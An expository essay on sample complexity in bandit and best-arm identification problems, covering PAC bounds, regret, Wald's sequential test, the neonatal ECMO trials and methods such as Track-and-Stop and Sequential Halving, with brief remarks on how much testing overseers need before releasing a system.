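# How much feedback an agent needs before it can tell good strategies from bad ones

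## What it means to learn which strategy is best

Sample complexity is the amount of feedback an agent needs before it can tell good strategies from bad ones. The agent may be a doctor comparing two drugs, a website comparing two layouts, or an AI system learning from people's reactions what they want from it. The agent has to learn by acting or by asking someone who knows. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how much feedback is enough and how little is too little. Their results bear on how long a deployed system acts before its experience can support its choices. During that time, it may follow a bad strategy with nothing in its records to show that the strategy is bad.

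### A shop assistant with two greetings

Suppose a shop installs a program that opens each customer chat with one of two greetings. Greeting A offers help, and greeting B mentions the week's discount. The program is the *agent*, which makes the choices, and the customers are its *environment*, which responds to them. Each greeting is an *option*. In papers, an option is called an "arm", after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and the repeated choice is called a bandit problem. The *reward* is a number that scores the result of a choice, here 1 if the customer buys and 0 if the customer leaves. Suppose 30 percent of customers buy after greeting A and 20 percent after greeting B, but the program does not know these rates. The *gap*, written Δ, is the difference in average reward between the best option and another one, so here Δ = 0.10.

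A *strategy* (called a "policy" in papers) is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation. "Always use A" is a strategy. If the greeting can depend on whether a customer is new or returning, two greetings make four strategies, and with ten kinds of customer they make 1,024. When actions also change the situation the agent faces next, the usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and moves the agent between states.

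*Feedback* is whatever the agent observes about how good a strategy is. The shop program sees how a customer responds to greeting A, but not how the same customer would have responded to B. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts this limited feedback with two more informative kinds. In the first, an investor who buys one stock can later see how all the others did. In the second, a seller whose customer accepts a price learns that the customer would also have accepted any lower price. The basic theory also assumes that each option's rewards are drawn independently from a distribution that stays the same, which is an idealisation for a shop.

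An agent can represent its uncertainty as probabilities, called its *prior* before any feedback and its *posterior* afterwards. Suppose the shop's owner knows that one of two greetings, A and B, sells to 30 percent of customers and the other to 20 percent, but not which is which, and so starts at even odds. If a customer sees A and buys, the posterior probability that A is the better greeting is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the customer leaves instead, it is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or about 0.47, so one customer changes the probability only a little either way. Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, uses posteriors of this kind to decide which of several website designs to show next. The method's results depend on the prior, and Slivkins lists as one drawback that the agent may not know the true one.

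### Accuracy and confidence

However many customers the program sees, it can't be certain which greeting is better, because an unlucky run is always possible. It also needs a great many customers to tell apart two greetings that sell almost equally well. If the greetings sell to 30 and 29.9 percent of customers, the program would need more than two million customers to name the better one with 95 percent confidence, and using that one would bring one extra sale per thousand customers.

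Learning theory therefore allows two tolerances. The first, ε (epsilon), is how far the agent's final choice may fall below the best one. The second, δ (delta), is the accepted chance that the learning process ends with a choice worse than that. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the shop asks for a greeting within two percentage points of the best, and accepts that about one shop in twenty running the same procedure may not get it. A method that meets these tolerances is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, and its sample complexity is the number of trials, episodes or answers it needs to meet them.

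Leslie Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, illustrated the idea with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. The learner wants to draw a sample whose types account for all but 1 percent of the marbles in the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where 1/h is both the share of the urn that may go unrepresented and the allowed chance that the sample misses more than that. With h = 100 and ten types, this comes to about 2,920 draws. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and these are ε for the share and δ for the chance. Some later work drops ε. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, call a method δ-PAC if it names exactly the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, which makes sense only if no two options tie for first place.

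### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The shop's owner might tell the program to keep trying both greetings until it can name the better one with 95 percent confidence. This is the *fixed-confidence* aim. The owner sets δ, and the number of customers needed depends on the results, so Kaufmann and colleagues define sample complexity here as the expected number of trials. Or the owner might have a trial period of exactly 600 customers, after which the program must name the better greeting. Under this *fixed-budget* aim, the program tries to make the chance of a wrong answer as small as it can within that number of trials.

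Or nobody wants a name at all, only sales. Then the measure is *regret*: the total reward lost while learning, compared with a stated reference strategy, usually that of using the best option from the start. If μ\* is the best average reward and μ(a_t) the average reward of the option used in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)].

A program that gives each greeting to 300 customers has a regret of 300 × 0.10, or 30 sales.

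The statistician Herbert Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed this last problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head, and stressed that it involves no terminal decision. He studied the rule of staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents a toss "due to ignorance", compared with as much as 50 cents for picking a coin at random and sticking to it. The 17.2-cent loss occurs with the least favourable pair of coins. With the shop's two greetings, the same rule would sell to 25.3 percent of customers, hardly better than the 25 percent from choosing blindly, and its success rate would never improve. Robbins also gave a rule whose average loss shrinks to zero. It uses whichever coin has done better so far, but tests each coin at fixed times that become increasingly rare.

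A method that is good at one of these aims can be poor at another. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved for three or more options that the smaller the regret a method guarantees during a trial, the larger the error it must risk in its final recommendation. A low-regret method soon drops an option that has only failed. Occasionally that option is the best one and has just been unlucky, but the method gathers too little further evidence to find out. Trying all options equally makes the expected shortfall of the recommendation fall exponentially with the length of the trial, while under the standard low-regret methods it falls only polynomially. This result applies to long trials, and Bubeck and colleagues found that low-regret methods can recommend better after short or moderate ones. The right aim depends on whether outcomes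 during the trial matter in themselves. In their example, the patients in a trial for a severe disease are the people to be cured, so regret matters, whereas a cosmetics firm testing creams before launch cares only about the cream it eventually sells.

Maximising successes does not always conflict with learning which option is better. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, reported that when an agent knows both success rates but not which option has which, it maximises expected successes by always using the option more likely to be the better one. Either option gives evidence about which is better, so the agent does not need to sacrifice expected successes to learn. Chernoff thought this made the problem a failure as a prototype, because it offered no useful comparison between the successes an agent gives up and the information it gains.

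### What is enough, and what is too little

An *upper bound* on sample complexity is proved by giving a method and showing that it succeeds with a certain amount of feedback. For the two greetings, the program could try each on 300 customers and name the one that sold more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its true value, implies that the chance of naming the wrong one is at most e⁻³, just under 5 percent, whenever the gap is at least 0.10. The 600 observations from both greetings are therefore enough.

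A *lower bound* has to hold for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Slivkins gives a simple example. A coin is either fair or slightly biased towards heads, by a known amount d, and a decision rule must be right 99 percent of the time in either case. Any such rule needs more than 1/(16d²) tosses. For d = 0.05 that is 25 tosses, which is far too low as an estimate. A direct calculation for tests of fixed length puts the real requirement near 2,150, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 3,700 are enough. The lower bound is more useful for showing the rate of growth. Halving d quadruples both the lower bound and the Hoeffding figure, so even the best rule needs a number of tosses that grows in proportion to 1/d².

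Bounds also differ in how much they assume about the success rates. A *worst-case* bound holds even for the least favourable rates. Slivkins shows that, with K options and T rounds, every method has regret of at least order √(KT) for some set of rates. The gaps in these bad cases are about √(K/T), which is too small for the agent to detect in time but large enough for its mistakes to add up. A *problem-specific* bound uses the actual gaps. Under such a bound, the regret of good methods grows only as the logarithm of T, multiplied by the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior options. In the greetings example, the 5 percent bound on the chance of error after 600 customers holds for any two rates at least 0.10 apart, but for rates of 30 and 20 percent the true chance is only about 0.2 percent.

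Problem-specific lower bounds apply only to methods that do reasonably well on every set of rates. Without this restriction, the bounds would be false, because a program that always uses A has no regret in a shop where A is best.

### How much one observation is worth

Behind most of these results stands a measure of evidence, the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*: the average evidence per observation that favours the true hypothesis over a given rival. Take a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time, with the rival hypothesis that it is fair. A head is 1.1 times as likely under the truth as under the rival, and a tail 0.9 times as likely. Logarithms turn these ratios into amounts that add up from toss to toss, +0.095 for a head and −0.105 for a tail. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average 0.0050 per toss. In general, if p is the true distribution and q the rival,

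KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)],

with the sum taken over all possible outcomes x. Odds of 99 to 1 require a total of ln 99, about 4.6, and the coin supplies that in some 920 tosses on average. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time yields 0.020 per toss and needs about 230.

The divergence between two hypotheses depends on which one is true. If the true coin has two heads and the rival is fair, seven heads in a row give odds of 128 to 1. If the true coin is fair and the rival has two heads, the first tail rules out the rival, and the divergence is infinite. Observations that are equally likely under both hypotheses provide no evidence, however many the agent collects. Lower-bound proofs use the fact that when the total divergence is small, no rule can behave very differently in the two cases.

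The 920 tosses are also fewer than the 2,150 of a fixed-length test, because an agent that checks the evidence as it comes in can stop early if the first results happen to be clear. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the two procedures for rewards that follow a bell curve and find that, as δ becomes small, stopping early cuts the expected number of observations to a quarter. This advantage exists when the agent knows the two averages and only has to match them to the options, but disappears when the averages are unknown.

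### Where the theory came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace bandit models to a 1933 paper by Thompson on medical trials. The next step was the sequential test, developed for industrial inspection during the Second World War, which Robbins credits above all to Abraham Wald. In such a test, an inspector examines items one by one and may accept or reject the lot at any stage, often after far fewer items than a fixed sample would take. In 1952 Robbins added the choice of what to sample next. In 1959 Chernoff studied experimenters who choose each experiment in turn and decide when to stop. Russo explains that Chernoff looked for rules that minimise the total cost of measurements and wrong verdicts, as the cost of a measurement shrinks towards zero and the cost of a wrong verdict stays the same. In 1984 Valiant, working in computer science, studied whole classes of rules instead of a few hypotheses.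 He also required the learner's computation to be feasible, a condition the statisticians had mostly left aside.

### The learning window

All these bounds are given in observations, but people who deploy a system want to know how long learning will take. The *learning window* is the time in which a deployed agent still cannot tell good strategies from bad ones. Its length is the amount of feedback the agent needs divided by the rate at which useful feedback arrives. The shop program needs 600 observations, which take one day to collect in an online shop with 600 customers a day. At a church organ dealer with one customer a week, they take 600 weeks, or about eleven and a half years. With an even split, the program forgoes the same 30 sales in both places, but at the organ dealer's it cannot justify its choice of greeting until those 600 weeks have passed. If the gap were 0.05 instead of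 0.10, the program would need four times as many observations, which would take four days in the online shop and 46 years at the organ dealer's.

The word "useful" matters in that definition. If the online shop records the outcome of only one chat in ten, its window lasts ten days. If an AI system is unsure which of two things its user wants, it can't learn the answer from tasks it would handle the same way under either reading of the instruction, and a thousand such tasks bring it no closer to the end of its window. The division also doesn't allow for change. The organ dealer's customers are unlikely to stay the same over twelve years, and the program may still be averaging in the reactions of people whose tastes no longer help predict what the next buyer will like.

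## Two treatments with unknown success rates

Suppose a clinic has two treatments for the same illness. Treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and treatment B cures 50 percent, but the doctors know neither rate. Each patient is one trial that ends in a cure or no cure, and no patient's result affects another's. The doctors want to identify the better treatment and accept a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong.

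### How many trials are enough

The simplest method is to give each treatment to n patients and pick the one with more cures. If A is the better treatment, this can go wrong only when B produces at least as many cures as A. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that. If a sum has independent terms that each lie within a fixed range, the chance that it falls short of its expected value by s or more is at most exp(−2s²/W), where W is the sum of the squared widths of those ranges.

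Here the sum is A's cures minus B's cures. It has 2n terms, each with a range of width 1, so W = 2n. Its expected value is nΔ, where Δ is the gap, and a mistake needs a shortfall of at least nΔ. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most

exp(−2n²Δ²/2n) = exp(−nΔ²).

This equals δ when n = ln(1/δ)/Δ². For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3.0, so a gap of 0.10 requires 300 patients per treatment, or 600 in all, as with the shop's two greetings. If the cure rates were 51 and 50 percent, the doctors would need 30,000 patients per treatment, or 60,000 in all. They have to fix n before they start, so they need to know the gap, or at least a lower bound on it.

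Detecting a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many patients, because chance variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients. With 300 patients on each treatment, chance typically moves the difference between the two observed cure rates by about 4 percentage points either way, so a gap of 10 points stands out. For a gap of 1 point to stand out equally well, the chance variation has to fall to about 0.4 points, which takes about 30,000 patients on each treatment.

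Hoeffding's inequality also gives a larger number of patients than necessary, because it covers every distribution within the range. A direct calculation for cures and failures shows that about 270 patients in total would bring the chance of error down to 5 percent for any two success rates at least 10 percentage points apart, if a coin toss settles ties.

### Why no method can do much better

The usual proof of a lower bound, called a change of measure, compares two worlds. In the true world, A cures 60 percent and B cures 50 percent. In the near-tie world, both cure about 55 percent, but B is slightly better. A method that is right 95 percent of the time for any cure rates must name A at least 95 percent of the time in the true world and at most 5 percent in the near-tie world. No method can do this if the two worlds produce similar data.

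Kaufmann and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality. The method's verdict is itself a yes-or-no observation, with a 95 percent chance of "A" in one world and 5 percent in the other. The KL divergence between those two chances is 0.95 ln 19 − 0.05 ln 19, or 2.65. The method computes its verdict from the patients' results, so the verdict cannot distinguish the worlds better than the results do. Hence

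E[N_A]·KL(0.60, 0.55) + E[N_B]·KL(0.50, 0.55) ≥ 2.65,

where E[N_A] and E[N_B] are the expected numbers of patients on each treatment, and KL(0.60, 0.55) is the evidence from one patient on A. Each patient on A supplies 0.0051 and each patient on B supplies 0.0050. Even if every patient supplied the larger amount, the method would need 2.65/0.0051, or about 520 patients on average. For cure rates of 51 and 50 percent, each patient supplies only about 0.00005, and the bound rises to about 53,000.

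The near-tie world at exactly 55 percent is not quite the hardest to exclude. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) gives the formula for the hardest one, which raises the bound only from 520 to 524. The formula also shows that a method that attains the bound would put 50.2 percent of its patients on A, so an even split loses almost nothing here, though with many options the best division is far from even.

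The bound of 520 patients is consistent with the trial of 270 because the two figures rest on different knowledge. The bound applies to methods that must be right for every pair of success rates, including near ties. The trial of 270 relies on a guarantee that the rates differ by at least 10 points, which rules out the near-tie world. The closest remaining alternative is a world in which the two treatments have swapped rates, and each patient provides about 0.020 of evidence against it, four times as much as before. The lower bound for doctors who can rely on the guarantee is therefore only about 130 patients.

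### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Wald's sequential test comes close to that figure of 130. Suppose the doctors know that one treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the other 50 percent, but not which is which. They treat patients in pairs, one on A and one on B. A pair with two cures or two failures is equally likely whichever treatment is better, so it adds no evidence. A pair in which only A's patient recovers has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if A is the better treatment and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 if B is. Each such pair multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5, and each pair in which only B's patient recovers divides them by 1.5.

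The doctors stop once the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26, they stop when one treatment leads by eight pairs. They then name the wrong treatment 3.8 percent of the time and treat 148 patients on average, compared with 270 in the fixed-length trial.

The sequential test saves patients when one treatment pulls ahead quickly. Close runs take more patients, and a few take more than the fixed trial would have. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test between two fully specified hypotheses with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. At a 5 percent error rate, the average saving is a little under half. It approaches the three quarters mentioned earlier only when the doctors demand a very small chance of error.

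### The price of not knowing the gap

Doctors seldom know the two success rates in advance, and without knowing the gap between them, they cannot choose the right lead beforehand. If the true rates are 51 and 50 percent and they still stop at a lead of eight, they choose the worse treatment 42 percent of the time. They would need a lead of 74, which takes about 13,300 patients on average.

Instead, they can let the required lead grow as the trial goes on. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that one such rule keeps the chance of error below δ for any gap. For cures and failures, the doctors stop after t patients in all if the lead exceeds √(tβ/2), where

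β = ln(1/δ) + 3 ln ln(1/δ) + 1.5 ln ln(et/2).

With δ = 0.05 and success rates of 60 and 50 percent, this rule typically stops after about 1,900 patients. With rates of 51 and 50 percent, it takes about 200,000. These numbers exceed the lower bounds of 520 and 53,000 mostly because the constants in β are conservative. The last term in β accounts for chance fluctuations in the lead. When two treatments are equally good, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the lead keeps returning to about √((t/2) ln ln t). If the required lead grew more slowly than this, the rule would eventually declare one treatment better by chance alone.

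Farrell proved in 1964 that some extra trials of this kind are unavoidable. In *Open Problem*, Chen and Li (2016) state the result in modern terms. For two options, any method that is reliable at every gap Δ needs on the order of (1/Δ²)·ln ln(1/Δ) trials in the worst case, and known methods match this. In methods that work in rounds, the double logarithm comes from the number of rounds. The method checks for gaps of about one half in round 1, about one quarter in round 2, and so on, so it needs about log₂(1/Δ) rounds to reach the true gap. Any round could give a wrong answer, so the method has to divide its total allowed error probability δ among them. This division adds trials only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is roughly ln ln(1/Δ).

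The double logarithm has little effect in practice. It is 0.8 for a gap of 0.1, 1.5 for 0.01 and 2.6 for one in a million. Under the rule of Kaufmann and colleagues, a gap ten times smaller takes about 107 times as many patients, compared with 100 times from the factor 1/Δ² alone.

### Why low regret and quick identification conflict

So far the aim has been to name the better treatment. If the doctors care only about the number of patients they cure, they want low regret, and a different bound applies. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a method whose regret grows slowly whatever the rates must, over a long run of T patients, lose at least about

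(Δ / KL(p_B, p_A)) · ln T

cures, where p_A and p_B are the two cure rates and A is the better treatment. With rates of 60 and 50 percent, the factor in front of ln T is 4.9. Each patient on B costs a tenth of a cure on average, so the method has to give B to about 49 ln T patients. In a run of a million, that comes to some 680 patients and 68 lost cures.

The logarithm comes from another comparison of two worlds, which differ only in B's cure rate. In the rival world, B cures slightly more than 60 percent of patients. A's patients respond the same way in both worlds, so only patients on B provide evidence. After m patients on B, the chance that its record would look this poor in the rival world is roughly e^(−m·KL). If the agent dropped B at that point, this would also be its chance, in the rival world, of using the worse treatment for the rest of the run. To keep the expected loss from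 growing in proportion to T, the agent has to keep testing B until e^(−m·KL) is about 1/T, which means m is about (ln T)/KL.

An agent that keeps to this minimum rate needs a million patients to collect 680 results on B, whereas an even split collects them from the first 1,360. Stopping early to name a winner can lose many cures later, even if the result is reliable enough to publish. Suppose the doctors split 600 patients evenly, name a winner with an actual 5 percent chance of being wrong, and use that treatment on the rest of a million patients. They lose 30 cures during the test and another 5,000 afterward on average, because one time in twenty they give the worse treatment to all the remaining patients.

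### The infant ECMO trials

Doctors faced this conflict in the 1980s with newborns whose lungs were failing. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a baby's blood through an artificial lung outside the body so that the baby's own lungs can rest. Several hospitals had reported that more than 80 percent of babies survived on ECMO, when they expected 20 percent or fewer of the same babies to survive on ventilators. None of these studies had a comparison group treated at the same time.

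Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted a randomised comparison but did not want to withhold ECMO from half the babies (*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, 1985). They used a rule called "randomized play-the-winner", which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw decides which treatment the next baby receives. The statisticians then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies. The draw increasingly favours whichever treatment is doing better, and it stops once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind.

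The first baby drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight all drew ECMO and survived. Given that every ECMO baby survived, the chance of eight such draws in a row was 3 in 11, so a split this lopsided was not rare. Two more babies then received ECMO under the stopping rule. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the one baby on conventional treatment died.

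Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved the benefit of ECMO. Many of their peers disagreed, and the change-of-measure argument shows why. Only babies who receive conventional treatment can provide evidence about it, and only one baby did. That baby's death was four times as likely if conventional treatment saves 20 percent of babies as if it saves 80 percent, so it shifted the odds between those two possibilities by a factor of four, however many babies survived on ECMO. The case for ECMO therefore rested on the belief that at least 80 percent of such babies would have died without it. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, recounts that the Michigan team gave no data on past patients to support that figure. He also notes that the baby who died had been the sickest in the study, and that another hospital had reported 15 survivors out of 15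 with a modified form of ventilation. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls, which would probably have put more than one baby on conventional treatment.

Ware and colleagues began a second trial at two Harvard hospitals in 1986. They assigned babies at random, in balanced blocks of four, until one treatment had four deaths, then gave all later babies the other treatment. By the end of randomisation, 9 of 9 babies had survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. In the second phase, 19 of 20 survived on ECMO. At the same hospitals in 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 comparable babies had died on conventional treatment. It did much better in the trial, so the historical figures were an unreliable substitute for a control group treated at the same time.

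It is hard to say when the doctors should have stopped. By Ware's calculation, Wald's test would have ended the trial only if ECMO had done better in the first five pairs with differing results, or in eight of the first nine. Four babies died on conventional treatment and none on ECMO, so there could have been at most four such pairs, and the test would have sent more babies to conventional treatment. Ware also calculated a posterior probability of 1 percent that ECMO was worse, using only the results of the 19 randomised babies, ignoring the hospitals' past records, and starting from equal weights on ECMO being better, equal or worse. Ware thought further randomisation difficult to defend at that point. In a comment printed with the article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the evidence had been ample before the Harvard trial began, so assigning any baby to conventional treatment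 was unethical. The dispute was largely about how much weight past patients deserve. Berry was right if Michigan's figures for earlier deaths were sound, but the Harvard result gave some reason to doubt that such figures carry over from one hospital to another.

The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group (1996), in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, reported a much larger trial, which enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The organisers stopped recruitment early because the advantage was clear. Mugford, Elbourne and Field (2008), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, pooled the UK trial with the three American ones and found that ECMO cut the risk of death before discharge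 by 56 percent, with about one extra survivor for every three babies treated. They warned that trials stopped early may exaggerate the benefit, because they often stop when chance has made the results look unusually good.

The Michigan team had therefore picked the right treatment, but they could not tell from their data how much better it was. They had also collected feedback slowly, at 12 babies in 18 months. At that rate, a trial of 185 babies would have taken about 23 years. The UK group shortened that time by recruiting in dozens of hospitals at once.

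### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

After the randomised trial, the Michigan hospital treated eight more eligible babies with ECMO and all survived, which made 19 survivors in a row. Bartlett and colleagues calculated with 99 percent confidence that the survival rate was at least 78.5 percent. At any lower rate, the chance of 19 survivors in a row would have been less than 1 percent, since 0.785¹⁹ is about 0.01. The same calculation shows how many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure.

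If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs that chance to be at most 0.05. This gives

n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)), or about 3/p when p is small.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 47,000.

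The number of trials needed grows as 1/p, not 1/p², even though the tester is looking for a difference of size p. When cure rates are near one half, results vary a great deal from patient to patient, which hides small differences. When failures are rare, nearly every trial comes out the same way, so there is much less noise. The number of trials needed depends on the variance divided by the square of the difference. The variance of a rare failure is about p, so the ratio is p/p², or 1/p. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance and would give 150 million trials instead of 30,000. Comparing two rare rates takes more trials than excluding one, though the number also scales as 1/p. A method that must be right whatever the rates are needs at least about 310,000 trials to tell a treatment that fails once in 10,000 uses from one that fails twice.

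The same calculation applies to testing a system before release. If overseers run 1,000 test cases and see no failures, they can exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 330, at 95 percent confidence. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass such a test nine times out of ten, and if it then handled a million requests a day, it would fail about 100 times daily. To exclude that rate before release, overseers who can check 1,000 cases a day need a month of clean results, and a panel of experts who can judge ten a day needs more than eight years. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use, and that testing can continue after a failure, which isn't true if the failure is irreversible.

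## Picking the best of many options

Suppose the clinic has ten treatments instead of two. One cures 60 percent of patients and the other nine cure 50 percent, and the doctors want to identify the best treatment with 95 percent confidence. Each extra treatment requires more patients and adds another chance that a worse treatment will look best by luck. The doctors also have to decide how to divide their patients among the treatments, which hardly mattered when there were two.

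### Trying every option equally

The simplest plan gives each of K options n trials and picks the one with the highest average. As in the two-treatment case, the chance that a particular inferior option matches or beats the best is at most exp(−nΔ²). The *union bound* extends this to many options: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of a wrong choice is therefore at most (K − 1)·exp(−nΔ²), which equals δ when

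n = ln((K − 1)/δ)/Δ².

For the ten treatments, this means 520 patients each, or 5,200 in all, compared with 600 for two treatments. If the doctors will accept any treatment within ε of the best, they can replace Δ with ε. The total is then of order K ln(K/δ)/ε². Russo traces equal division with this guarantee to work by Bechhofer in 1954.

### Dropping options along the way

Dividing trials equally wastes many of them on plainly bad options. *Successive elimination* tries every remaining option once per round and keeps a confidence interval around each average. The agent drops an option when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of the leader's. The intervals have to be wide enough to hold for all options and all rounds at once, so the number of trials needed per option again grows with the logarithm of K.

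An option whose success rate is Δ_a below the best is eliminated after a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ_a², ignoring logarithmic factors, so the total number of trials is roughly proportional to the sum of these terms. Suppose one treatment cures 60 percent of patients, one cures 50 percent, and the other eight cure 20 percent. The eight have gaps of 0.40 and add 6.25 each to the sum. The top two add 100 each, because the best treatment has to be tested until the second-best is eliminated. The sum is 250, compared with 1,000 if all ten were tested until the end. If the other nine treatments all cured 50 percent, elimination would save little, because they would all tend to be eliminated late.

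Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour removed the factor ln K with *median elimination*. Each round tries all remaining options equally often and drops the half with the lower averages. A round may drop the best option, as long as it keeps a nearly equal one. It fails only if at least half of the options are clearly worse than the best and still look better than it. If each poor option has a chance p of looking better, the chance that at least half of all the options do so is at most 2p, however many there are, so the method doesn't need a union bound over K options.

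Each round of median elimination halves the number of options and reduces the allowed error to 3/4 of its previous value. Trials per option rise by a factor of 16/9, which is less than 2, so later rounds take fewer trials in total and the overall number stays of order K ln(1/δ)/ε². But the constant is very large. In the original version, the first round alone would take about 306,000 trials for ten options with ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, so median elimination is mainly a result about how the number of trials grows with K.

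### The least any method can use

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that every reliable method needs a number of trials of order

(Σ 1/Δ_a²)·ln(1/δ),

where the sum runs over the inferior options. Chen and Li stress that this holds for every set of success rates, not only for the hardest. The proof applies the change-of-measure argument to each inferior option in turn, with a rival world where that option alone differs and is slightly better than the best. For the ten treatments, take the variance of each result as 0.25, which is nearly exact at these cure rates, and treat the results as if they followed a bell curve. Each trial on an inferior treatment then supplies Δ²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.02 of evidence. The required total is 2.65, as before, so each of the nine needs at least 133 trials.

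Garivier and Kaufmann obtained a stronger bound by considering all rival worlds at once. If τ is the number of trials at which the method stops, then

E[τ] ≥ T\* · kl(δ, 1 − δ), with 1/T\* = max over w of min over λ of Σ w_a·KL(μ_a, λ_a).

Here kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the same required total of evidence, 2.65 for δ = 0.05. For each option a, w_a is its share of the trials, μ_a is its true success rate, and λ_a is its success rate in a hypothetical world with a different best option.

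The formula for T\* can be read as a game. The agent chooses what share of trials each option gets, and an opponent who knows these shares picks the rival world against which an average trial supplies the least evidence. The agent therefore chooses the shares that make this minimum as large as possible. T\* is the number of trials needed for one unit of evidence at those shares.

The opponent's best reply changes only two options. The best option's rate falls and one other option's rate rises until they meet at an average of their true rates, weighted by their shares of the trials. When all gaps are equal, the agent's best choice is to give the top option a share of 1/(1 + √(K − 1)) and divide the rest evenly. With ten treatments, that is a quarter of the patients for the best treatment and a twelfth for each of the others. The two rates then meet at 57.5 percent, and an average trial supplies

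(1/4) × 0.025²/0.5 + (1/12) × 0.075²/0.5 = 0.00125.

T\* is therefore 800, and the doctors need at least 800 × 2.65, or about 2,120 patients, with 530 on the best treatment and 177 on each of the others. With two treatments, the same calculation gives T\* = 200 and 530 patients, so ten treatments need four times as many patients as two. The best treatment gets the largest share because its results are used in all nine comparisons, while the results of any other treatment are used in only one. Dividing the patients equally would raise T\* only to 1,000 and the bound to 2,650 patients.

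Unequal gaps change the numbers far more. In the example with eight treatments at 20 percent, T\* is about 226, so the bound is about 600 patients. The eight poor treatments add only 70 patients to the number needed to compare the two leading ones alone.

### Track-and-Stop

The best share of trials to give each option depends on the success rates, which the agent doesn't know. After each trial, Garivier and Kaufmann's method, *Track-and-Stop*, calculates the shares that would be best if the current averages were correct, then tries the option furthest behind its share. With K options, the method gives priority to any that has had fewer than about √t − K/2 of the first t trials, so that an early run of bad luck cannot rule out a good option.

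The stopping rule compares the leading option with each of the others. For each pair, it finds the success rates that make the results most likely if the leader is better, and those that make them most likely if it is not. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods measures the evidence for the leader. The agent stops when the smallest of these values exceeds a threshold, which for yes-or-no results can be ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), where t is the number of trials so far, K is the number of options, and δ is the allowed probability of picking the wrong one.

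Garivier and Kaufmann proved that with this threshold, the expected number of trials divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T\* as δ shrinks to zero. At ordinary confidence levels, the method still needs many more trials than the lower bound. In the ten-treatment example, evidence grows by about 1/800 per trial, so it reaches the threshold after about 12,000 patients, nearly six times the minimum.

In simulations with δ = 0.1, Garivier and Kaufmann found that even a stopping threshold much lower than their proof covers was more cautious than necessary. For options with success rates of 50, 45, 43 and 40 percent, Track-and-Stop took about 4,050 trials on average, compared with a lower bound of about 1,700. A standard elimination method took 9,590, but an elimination method with the new stopping statistic took only 4,516, so most of the improvement in this case came from deciding better when to stop.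 With five options at 30, 21, 20, 19 and 18 percent, how trials were divided among the options mattered more. Track-and-Stop took about 1,400 trials and the improved elimination method took 3,078, because elimination always tries the last two options equally often, when the best option should have been tried clearly more often than the runner-up.

Russo's *top-two sampling* is a simpler rule that does nearly as well. The agent finds the two options most likely to be best under its posterior and flips a coin to decide which to try. With a fair coin, half of all trials go to the best option in the long run. Russo proved that the posterior probability of a wrong answer then shrinks at no less than half the best possible exponential rate. The loss is smaller for the ten treatments, since giving half the trials to the best treatment leads to the same figure of 1,000 as equal shares.

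### When the number of trials is fixed

Now suppose the doctors have a fixed total of 2,000 patients. The usual methods again drop options in rounds. *Sequential Halving*, as *Box Thirding* (2026) describes it, divides the trials among several rounds. In each round, it tries the remaining options equally often and then drops the worse half. With ten options, there could be four rounds of 500 trials. The ten options would get 50 trials each, the five that remain 100 each, the next three about 167 each, and the last two 250 each. *Successive Rejects* drops one option at a time.

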